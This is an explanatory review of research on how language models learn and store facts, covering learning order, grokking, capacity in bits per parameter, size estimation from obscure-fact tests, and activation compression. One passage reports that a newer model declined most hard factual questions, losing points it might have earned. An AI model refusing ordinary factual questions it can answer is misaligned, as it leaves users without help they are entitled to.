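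Researchers ask every checkpoint the same questions and record when the model first answers each one correctly. If two checkpoints are far apart, researchers can't tell in what order the model learned things between them. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B at intervals of about 21 billion tokens. The first checkpoint came after 20 billion tokens, so the study can't show the order in which the model learned things before then.

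When a fact counts as learned also depends on the threshold used. OLMo first reached 80% accuracy at the fifth checkpoint for facts mostly about places, but only at the fourteenth for facts whose answer is a person's name, such as a film's director. Scores for names were much higher when the researchers only required the correct token to be among the model's ten most probable, so a looser threshold would probably have shown a smaller gap.

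General knowledge can seem to be learned before specific facts if test scores aren't corrected for chance, because the answer to "Is Paris a city?" is much easier to guess than the capital of Palau.

Frequency is harder to deal with. The training text implies that capitals are cities far more often than it mentions Ngerulmud, so the concept would normally appear first even if the model learned both in the same way. Hakimi and colleagues similarly suggest that the delay with names occurs because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places to choose from.

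### Why broad distinctions can come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the exact order of learning for a very simple network that learns to predict an item's properties from its name. The network has two weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. The table below slightly extends the paper's example.

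| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition splits this table into four patterns. The strongest is what all the items have in common, with a singular value $s$ of 2.65. The difference between animals and plants has a value of 1.73, and the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose have a value of 1 each. If $a$ is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, their solution implies that

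$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{\tau}\,a\,(s - a),$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. The growth rate depends on $a$ because the error signal for each matrix passes through the other one, so a pattern that is still weak in both matrices grows slowly. From a starting strength of $\epsilon$, learning a pattern takes a time of about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the network learns what all the items share by about $2.1\tau$, the difference between animals and plants by $3.0\tau$, and the two finer differences by $4.6\tau$. In a network with only one matrix that starts from zero, every pattern instead reaches half its final strength at the same moment.

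Learning in this order also produces temporary errors. Once the network has learned the two broader patterns, it predicts 0.5 for whether a salmon flies, because of the canary and the salmon, only the canary flies. The prediction falls to 0 as the network learns the difference between them. A checkpoint saved between these two stages would seem to contain a false fact about salmon, though the network just hasn't learned to tell the two animals apart yet.

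This network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data. Saxe and colleagues show that if the categories at a middle or narrow level differ sharply enough, they have the larger singular values and the network learns them first instead. Their theory also assumes tiny initial weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. It gives a reason to expect that a language model learns "animal" before "bird", but transformers differ enough from this network that researchers have to check.

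### The plateau before individual facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed differences in frequency by inventing people who all appeared equally often. They trained an 8-layer transformer on short biographies giving six attributes for each person, including birthplace and employer. They then tested it on each person using sentences it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting its training text.

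A model can learn that a birthplace is a city, and how common each city is, without learning anything about individuals. If birthplaces were spread evenly over 100 cities, the lowest loss it could reach this way would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A lower loss requires information about particular people.

The transformer reached this baseline very early in training. Its loss then stayed level for a long time before falling again as the model learned who was born where. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

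To find out what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved the model's attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) at different points in training. They then trained several new models from scratch, each forced to use one of the saved sets of patterns. The model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the original plateau, but when it used patterns from roughly the first thousand steps, it learned more slowly than it did with an untrained model's patterns.

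In this experiment, the model learned general knowledge first, but the attention patterns that produced it probably slowed the learning of specific facts. Those patterns concentrated on the words that express the relation, which are enough to predict that a birthplace will be a city. But to learn one person's birthplace, the model has to connect the answer to the person's name, and the error signal reaches the name mainly through attention. Learning specific facts depended on a shared way of retrieving them, which developed during the plateau.

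Experiments with unequal frequencies support this account. Zucchet and colleagues made the probability of the $i$-th person proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau, although the model then took longer to learn about the rarest people. Training on a small group of people first and on everyone afterwards worked better still, because the model could develop its attention patterns on the small group and use them for the rest.

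When the researchers later trained the model on facts about new people, it lost much of the information it had stored about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed. A small network with only an MLP layer showed the same kind of loss, so training on the new facts probably overwrote associations in the MLP layers but left the retrieval mechanism intact.

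### Component roles during pretraining

Hakimi and colleagues looked for a similar order in OLMo, a model trained on ordinary text, using 160 facts from ten relations. For each token the model predicted, they traced the calculation backwards and kept only the attention heads and MLP layers that contributed more than a set amount. They then assigned each component a role according to the tokens it helped to predict.

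| Role | Tokens that count | An attention head qualifies if it contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in the sentences | More than 10% of them, on average |
| Entity | Subjects and answers | More than 10% of them, on average |
| Relation-answer | Answers within one relation | More than 10% of them, on average |
| Fact-answer | The answer to one fact | More than 10% of its tokens |

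A head that qualified for several roles received only the broadest one. The number of heads in most roles rose steeply during training.

| Attention heads | First checkpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including entity heads | 113 | 423 |

General heads fell from 83% of active heads to 55%, so specialized heads became more important later in training. Individual heads seldom changed from general to specialized, though Hakimi and colleagues describe the shift as general components specializing. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head stayed general 95% of the time. Many new fact-answer heads had previously been inactive, and relation-answer heads were more likely to become general than general heads were to become relation-answer heads.

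The fact-answer role is also weak evidence of specialization. If an answer has only one token, a head qualifies by contributing to that token once, while a general head has to contribute across the whole dataset. A head near the cutoff can therefore gain or lose the role by chance. Only 48% of fact-answer heads kept their role until the next checkpoint. At the last intermediate checkpoint, their overlap with the final model was still about 0.2, but that checkpoint came after only 838 billion of about 2.7 trillion tokens.

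The MLP layers appeared much more stable, and most remained general. Around the seventh and eighth checkpoints, when accuracy passed 80%, many changed to the relation-answer role, but they rarely stayed specialized. This doesn't show that MLP layers lack specific facts, because the researchers treated each layer as a single component, and a layer with thousands of neurons will contribute to almost every token even if many of its neurons are narrow. They also used a 90% cutoff for MLP layers instead of 10%.

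### When a rule replaces memorized answers

A model can also learn a general rule after it has memorized specific answers. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has learned to answer its training examples correctly. Researchers first observed it in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorizes the sums in its training data and fails on the others. After much more training, it learns the rule and begins to answer the others correctly too.

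Zucchet and colleagues suggest that models first memorize as a shortcut, then stop relying on it later in training because of regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Using one rule can require smaller weights than storing a long list of separate answers.

A model has to memorize that Paris is the capital of France, but it can learn a rule for combining that fact with others. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) compared two ways for a model to combine facts without writing out the steps. In composition, the answer to one lookup is the subject of the next, as in finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In comparison, the model looks up two facts separately, such as two people's ages, and compares them.

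The rule that emerged through grokking also worked on facts that had not appeared in any combined training question when the task was comparison, but not when it was composition. The paper's explanation is that in comparison, a transformer can look up both ages at once in its lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. In composition, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it happens in higher layers, which need their own copy of the fact. The model learns that copy only for facts that were used as the second step during training.

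A model that uses the same weights in every layer could do without two copies, and earlier work found that such models can learn to compose facts in new combinations. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined such models and found that, on familiar kinds of cases, they followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. Grokking fitted memorized facts into this path instead of creating a new one. The paper also found that grokking and acquiring the general mechanism can each happen without the other. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model has replaced memory with a rule.

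### Networks that generalize first and memorize later

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (September 2026) observed the opposite order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They invented a language with six categories of ten words each. Each sentence had one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and one from the sixth category at the beginning or end. The training data covered half of the 100,000 possible A-to-E combinations.

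They measured how many bits a network needed for each sentence, which is $-\log_2$ of the sentence's probability. A network that knows nothing needs $6\log_2 60 = 35.4$ bits. One that knows the grammar but has no memory of particular sentences needs

$$1 + 6\log_2 10 = 20.9 \text{ bits},$$

one for the position of the sixth category's word and $\log_2 10$ for each of the six words.

Three small transformers all first moved toward 20.9 bits on both training sentences and new combinations. The smallest, a one-layer network, stayed close to that level. In the other two, training sentences later needed fewer bits and new combinations needed more. By the end, the two-layer network gave training sentences a higher probability than new ones in about 88% of comparisons, and the four-layer network did so in nearly all of them.

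The larger networks gained very little from this. Even perfectly memorizing which half of the combinations was in the training data could reduce the number of bits for those sentences by only one more. But the number of bits for a new combination can rise without limit as its probability approaches zero, and it rose substantially in the four-layer network.

This contrasts with grokking, but differences between the experiments could explain why. Wang and colleagues used no regularization, and their networks went through the training sentences about 128 times. The rule in clock arithmetic also gives the exact answer, so memorizing adds nothing once a network has learned the rule, but the grammar leaves ten possible words at each position, so memorizing can still improve the predictions. Their result is still evidence against the proposal that models generalize only after they run out of room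 to memorize.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

The same questions arise when developers fine-tune a finished model on new facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models biomedical and academic facts, almost none of which the models knew beforehand. For example, they taught them that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models could soon state both facts, but usually couldn't say which drug targets genes expressed in embryos.

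The researchers then copied the activations at the first entity in the question, here "embryo", from one layer into another in the same model. This adds no new information, since the model has already computed those activations. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B, which recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts when asked directly.

| Condition | Combining two facts in sequence | Finding the entity that two facts share |
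|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Activations from an unrelated fact | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| The model's own activations, moved to another layer | 50.4% | 95.6% |

Moving activations from early or late layers into middle ones was most effective. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact in layers that suffice for stating it, but not in the middle layers that combine it with other facts. Once the model can state the fact, its error is close to zero, so further training changes the weights little.

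The 50.4% is an upper bound, because the researchers used the layers that worked best. Unrelated activations also helped, so part of the effect isn't specific to the fact, especially for shared entities. A training method based on the explanation is better evidence. During fine-tuning, the researchers pulled the entity's activations in a middle layer toward those in a later one. Without any intervention at test time, this nearly doubled accuracy on facts in sequence in two Qwen models and raised it by a relative 20% or so in two Llama models. The models still memorized the facts as well as before. Applying the method to tokens before the entity, or between two late layers, helped little or not at all.

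### Learning questions and facts together

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They trained one copy on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and another on a random mixture of both. When asked about the other 5,000 people, the copy trained in stages answered 35.9% of the questions correctly and the copy trained on the mixture answered 74.7%, although both could complete at least 97% of the biographical statements.

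Training in separate stages reduced accuracy most for attributes later in the biography. Accuracy was 78.9% for birth dates, which always came first, and 19.1% for jobs, which came fourth. The activations from which the model predicted a job differed between a full biography and a question, but much less between a single sentence and a question. The model had apparently learned to recall the job after three other sentences about the person, which a question doesn't include. Mixed training made these activations more alike.

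The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the mixed copy received 10,571 updates and the other 7,220. But Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals also suggests that timing matters. In that experiment, the model practiced several forms of question before it saw the new facts. Questions seem to help most if the model has learned how to answer them by the time it stores the facts, so they don't have to be mixed with the facts.

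Jang and colleagues tested this more directly. While the model learned new capitals, they shifted its context state (the activations just before the answer) toward the state that another form of question produces, but left the training sentences unchanged. When they later tested the model without the shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training.

A model may need very little practice with questions if it has stored the facts in a suitable form. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a one-layer transformer whose MLP already held a set of facts, each retrievable from its subject and relation. The model had to infer a relation from two examples in the prompt and apply it to a new subject. As few as eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. Zhang and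 colleagues' model was trained on questions about 5,000 people and still failed on most of the others, which suggests that the biographies had left the facts in a form that was hard to retrieve when answering questions.

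## Measuring how many facts the weights can hold

A model's weights can hold only a limited number of facts. Researchers usually measure this capacity in bits per parameter, so they first need to know how many bits each fact takes up.

### What a fact costs in bits

Picking one of $n$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 n$ bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. If the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 candidates, and storing the right one takes about 9 bits. When some values are more likely than others, storing a value to which the model would already assign probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A value that follows with certainty from other knowledge has probability 1 and takes no bits.

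General knowledge saves storage by raising $p$. Suppose a country has 32 cities, so storing which one is the capital takes 5 bits. If the model has learned that the largest city is the capital three times out of four, and treats the other 31 as equally likely, then a capital that fits the pattern, such as Paris, takes 0.4 bits. One that breaks it takes about 7, and the average is about 2. The model also has to store the rule, but one copy serves every country. If the model doesn't use the rule and memorizes each capital separately, it still uses 5 bits for each.

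### Capacity measured with invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and assigned them random attributes, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn about each person.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
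| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Working city | follows from the employer | 0 |

These add up to about 47.6 bits per person. The working city adds nothing to this total because it is always where the employer has its headquarters. If the researchers had drawn it separately from 200 cities, storing it for a million people would have taken another 7.6 million bits. As it is, a model only has to store the headquarters city of each of the 263 employers, which takes about 2,000 bits.

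They trained models with a modified GPT-2 architecture on the biographies and used each model's loss to calculate how many bits it had learned per parameter:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of people. $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average total losses on a person's name and attributes. Dividing the losses by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. A model that always gives the right attributes has $p_2 = 0$ and gets all 47.6 bits. A model that can only narrow the birth city down to two equally likely options, but gets the other attributes right, gets 46.6. A model that guesses at random gets none. The words between the attributes don't count. Storing which names appear in the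 data adds about 7 bits per person when there are a million people.

A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), points out that researchers have to vary both the number of facts and the size of the model to measure capacity. If the data covers too few people, the model learns every fact and has unused capacity, so $R$ is low only because there were no more facts to learn.

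Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of people described in the training data from 10,000 to 10 million, and the size of the models from 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, mostly in different wordings, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. With 100 appearances per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. How much a model stores therefore depends on how often each fact appears in training as well as on the model's size.

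Models without MLP layers also reached about 2 bits after 1,000 appearances, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 appearances, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. The result at 1,000 appearances is a reason to be careful about calling the MLP the model's memory, although a transformer with both kinds of layer may still store most of its facts in the MLP.

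Models also store fewer facts when much of their training text is uninformative. With 100 appearances per fact, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven of every eight training tokens were uninformative as when none were. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Without that token, models trained with 1,000 appearances per fact still stored less useful knowledge, by a factor of 1.3, than models trained with 100 appearances per fact and no uninformative text.

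Models can't always use the facts they store. Capacity was still close to 2 bits per parameter when each biography had a single wording, but earlier experiments by the same researchers had found that models could hardly use facts learned this way to answer questions. When the wording varied, the models could answer questions about the stored facts after fine-tuning.

### Why random strings give a higher figure

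Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained the models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

The higher figure is compatible with the lower one because the two experiments count different things. A model trained on biographies has to learn names and attributes, sentence patterns, and how to find an attribute from a name in many wordings. All of this uses weights, but the 2-bit figure includes only the names and attributes. With random strings, everything the model memorizes counts toward the total. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap.

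For an 8-billion-parameter model, 2 bits per parameter comes to 16 billion bits, or 2 GB, and 3.6 bits comes to 3.6 GB. At 16 bits per weight, the model itself takes up 16 GB. Both capacity figures assume that nothing else uses the space, but a real model also needs its weights for other things, such as grammar and reasoning. The 2-bit figure also assumes that training repeats every fact about 1,000 times, which is unlikely for obscure facts.

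Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, is more than enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This estimate is much less certain than their capacity measurements, because nobody has counted the facts in those texts in the same way.

According to Li's summary, Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until their capacity is full, and that grokking begins at that point. This makes sense if a full model can't memorize more examples and a general rule would take less space. But filling capacity can't be the only route to a general rule, since the small networks of Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott generalized before they memorized.

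### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Li reverses the capacity calculation. If each parameter can hold only a few bits, the number of obscure facts a model can state sets a minimum for its parameter count, even if the developer keeps that count secret. The paper is a single-author preprint by the chief scientist of Pine AI, who used a coding agent to run the experiments and write the text.

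The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions. A question belongs to the first tier if the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, can answer it, to the second if the next model can but the smallest can't, and so on. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six models answered.

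Li then tested 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Average accuracy over the seven tiers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. When Li used accuracy to predict size, the 90% prediction interval ran from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For a model estimated at 100 billion parameters, the interval was about 31 billion to 320 billion.

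The straight line is partly a result of how Li chose the questions. The five open models that define the tiers have about 0.5, 8, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, so each is roughly 4 to 15 times as large as the one before. If every tier counts equally, the score rises by about one tier from each model to the next, which produces a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that one of these models answered correctly but a larger one missed. The correlation is still informative, because most of the 93 models weren't used to choose the questions, but it doesn't measure how many facts a model stores in total.

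In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) repeated the analysis from the paper's first version, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models, which guess more often. They also flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else in the field.

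Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the lower number either, and present it as evidence of how unreliable the estimates are. Li replied that the paper had been premature and that "no single point estimate is honest". His revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. It gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

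The correlation with size held up much better. Size explained between 78% and 92% of the variance, depending on the scoring. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total size explained 67% of the variance, while the number of parameters active for each token explained only 41%. This suggests that all the experts store facts, but Benjamin and Lawrence note that the active parameter counts fall in a narrow range, which makes them look like worse predictors than they are.

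### Whether reasoning compresses and facts do not

Li also used the test to check whether newer models store facts more efficiently than older ones of the same size. He compared his results with the Densing Law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They estimated that the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months.

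If factual knowledge followed this law, a new model would match one twice its size from a few months earlier. Li uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, and doubling a model's size raises its score on his test by about 4.5 points, so accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, he found a rise of only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Benjamin and Lawrence found the same flat trend in the first version's data when they controlled for the developer and the model family, left out reasoning modes, and changed the scoring.

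This is good evidence that recall of obscure facts has improved far more slowly than the Densing Law predicts. It is weaker evidence that recall hasn't improved at all, because at the top of Li's interval, the factual knowledge in a model of a given size would still double about every 14 months.

Li concludes that reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters but facts cannot. The claim about facts is based on information theory, since no model can store a random fact in fewer bits than the fact contains. But real models may not have reached this limit. Even the best of Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and they kept that capacity when the researchers stored each weight in 8 bits. Most models probably store fewer than 2 bits per parameter of rare facts, because their training text doesn't repeat such facts often enough. Better training could therefore improve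 recall without compressing any fact below its minimum size.

The trend may instead reflect what developers chose to train on. If newer models were trained on more mathematics, code and synthetic text, they may have had less exposure to obscure facts, which could have canceled out other improvements. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested models of similar size on better-known facts, such as capitals, official languages and book authors. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 53% correctly, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model 64%, and a Ministral-3 base model with at most 14 billion parameters 78%. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, Qwen3 reportedly on 36 trillion, and Ministral-3 on 1 to 3 trillion. Neither size nor the amount of text explains that order, so the choice of text or the training method probably matters.

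Question selection is a less convincing explanation for the flat trend. Li's test is narrow because it excludes answers that a model could work out, but SimpleQA, another factual benchmark, gave a similar result. At a fixed model size, SimpleQA scores rose by 0.03 points a month, compared with 0.58 for the exam questions in MMLU and 1.99 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond. However, the SimpleQA comparison includes only ten models, and the models' developers reported all the scores for these benchmarks.

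Refusals could hide some improvement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, where the older model declined 15%. The time trend includes only open models, and a similar rise in refusals among them would make newer ones seem less knowledgeable. The trend was also flat in the paper's first version, which scored a refusal above a wrong answer, so refusals are less likely to explain the whole result. However, a model that knows an answer and declines to give it loses the point under either scoring rule.

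The claim about reasoning is also uncertain. Models of the same size could score higher because they practiced more on similar problems, which wouldn't show that the skill takes up fewer weights. If reasoning did take up less space, a model of the same size should have more room for facts, and Li's flat trend shows no sign of that. But the freed space may be small, or training may not fill it with the facts he tested.

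### Size and frequency together

Which facts a model remembers depends on how common they are as well as on the model's capacity. Rare facts are harder to learn and tend to be the first to disappear when researchers remove weights. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how model size and frequency together affect recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and others with fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against databases.

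For the 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters that don't use a mixture of experts, they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variance across all 16 models, and 74–94% within a single model family. The higher figures come from only three to six models each, but the difference again suggests that training matters as well as size.

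Near the middle of this formula's curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 22 points in most model families, while a tenfold increase in published works on a topic raised it by about 8. Very roughly, a model ten times as large should therefore do as well on a topic with several hundred times fewer works.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with superposition, in which concepts with overlapping directions interfere with each other. In their account, the model recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than the interference. More dimensions reduce the interference, and more mentions in the training text strengthen the signal. They acknowledge that their data fit this account but don't rule out others. A simpler explanation is that larger models have room for more of the rarer facts.

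The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of frequency, because a topic with more papers has more facts to learn, and new papers may not repeat the facts in old ones. The models could give any references on a topic, so they probably gave the most famous ones. Good answers on a large topic therefore don't mean that a model has stored most of the topic's literature.

An entity's fame can be a poor guide to how often training text states a particular fact about it. In Li's data, models got the names of obscure entities right 30% of the time and their founding years 26% of the time. For the most prominent entities, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but few of them include the date it opened. The prominent group contained only 39 questions, but the result agrees with Wang and Bagci's finding that mentions of the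 capital are a better predictor of whether a model keeps a fact than mentions of the country.

With enough training, frequency may matter less. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the real one. In 17 of 31 models, the true capital was given more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The test measures whether a model answers from memory rather than from the prompt, not whether it has stored the capital. The researchers offer two possible explanations for the Qwen3 result. Qwen3 may have learned even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly from its much larger training set, or the frequency counts, which come from general web, news and Wikipedia text, may not match its training data.

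## Testing whether stronger models have more compressed and more similar representations

A larger model can store more facts in its weights, but it may also organize its activations differently. Some researchers claim that stronger models compress their inputs more, keeping what helps to predict the output and discarding the rest. Others claim that stronger models have activations more similar to one another's, even when they were trained differently. Both claims depend heavily on how researchers measure compression and similarity. Neither measurement separates general concepts from specific facts, so together the claims might suggest, but don't show, that stronger models rely more on general knowledge.

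### Complexity and expressivity

One way to define the compression of activations comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied it to large language models. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the activations and $Y$ the text that follows. Complexity, written $I(X;Z)$, is how many bits of information the activations carry about the input. Expressivity, written $I(Y;Z)$, is how many bits they carry about the output. Conklin and colleagues measure compression by the ratio

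$$\frac{\text{expressivity}}{\text{complexity}} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}.$$

In theory this ratio can't exceed 1, because the model computes its activations from the input and has no other information about the text that follows. Conklin and colleagues call a ratio of 1 the bound.

Suppose a model receives only eight equally likely prompts that ask for the capitals of France, Italy, China and Japan in two wordings each. Identifying the prompt takes 3 bits, and identifying the correct answer takes 2.

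| What the activations distinguish | Complexity | Expressivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight prompts | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The four countries | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only Europe from Asia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the two wordings | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Activations that distinguish all eight prompts contain one bit about the wording, which doesn't affect the answer. Discarding that bit raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1. But activations that distinguish only the continents also have a ratio of 1, without distinguishing Paris from Rome. A high ratio therefore means that the activations carry little irrelevant information, but they may still carry too little information for the model to state a specific fact.

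### Expansion and compression during training

Conklin and colleagues measured complexity and expressivity at many checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 models. Early in the 7B model's training, its activations gained information about the output. Once the loss began to level off, complexity slowly fell while expressivity held steady, so the ratio of expressivity to complexity rose. This compression took up most of training. The 32B model went through the same two phases, which Tishby and Zaslavsky had predicted for neural networks in 2015.

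The 1B model expanded its activations in the same way, but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training. Their evidence for the 7-billion threshold is weak, because the smaller models they base this on have at most 1.7 billion parameters. These include SmolLM2 models, which also failed to approach the bound.

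The Pythia models showed the opposite pattern. The 1.4B model compressed its activations, while the 6.9B model was still expanding them late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model needed more training. Both Pythia models were trained on less than a tenth as much text as the smallest OLMo-2 model, which may be why the smaller Pythia model compressed. If so, compression depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, so it doesn't begin at a fixed parameter count.

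They also measured how much the activations reflect the current token and how much they reflect the few tokens before it. The word "capital" means something different after "France's" than after "venture", so an activation that only identifies the word is of limited use. The current token accounted for a larger share of the information in the 1B model than in the larger models. Among 47 finished models, those with a smaller share for the current token and a larger share for the preceding ones tended to score higher on benchmarks.

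### Whether compression predicts performance

The 47 open models come from six families. Conklin and colleagues compared each model's measurements with its average score on six benchmarks, which cover exam questions, graduate-level science, mathematics, two kinds of reasoning, and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations, with the first three measures calculated for single tokens.

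| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The evidence that compression is associated with performance is the correlation of 0.52, which suggests that the ratio accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranks (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

The 0.76 is based on preference information, not compression. Conklin and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled preferred and the other rejected, and measured how much information the activations contain about a response's label. They acknowledge that the preferred responses in their data are often more relevant or more correct. A model with more preference information may therefore be better at recognizing correct answers, which would help it on most of the benchmarks.

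The ratio predicted scores on benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, but not instruction following. Its correlation with instruction-following scores was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information.

None of the six benchmarks isolates the recall of specific facts. MMLU-Pro, for example, uses multiple-choice exam questions that emphasize reasoning over recall. So the correlations are poor evidence that a model with more compressed activations knows more facts. The 47 models also aren't independent, since models in the same family often share training data and methods. Better training could improve both compression and benchmark scores without one causing the other.

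### Limits of the measurement

In theory, the input is all the text before the current position, and the output is all the text after it. Most long passages occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues could not estimate probabilities for them. They used sequences of one to four tokens instead, and the correlation of 0.52 is based on single tokens only.

If the prompt mentioned France 50 tokens earlier, information about France in the current activation doesn't count toward complexity. A model could therefore lower its measured complexity by replacing information about the current token with information about earlier text. The stronger models may have done this instead of simply discarding information. A larger share of the information in their activations is about preceding tokens, which is consistent with this explanation.

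The method for estimating information also simplifies the activations. It comes from Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, the doctoral thesis of the study's first author. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rescale every activation vector to length 1.
2. Compare its direction with 100 random directions, and turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
3. Average these shares over all tokens, or over the occurrences of one token, and calculate the entropy, which is high when the shares are spread evenly.
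4. Subtract the average entropy for individual tokens from the overall entropy, and average the result over layers.

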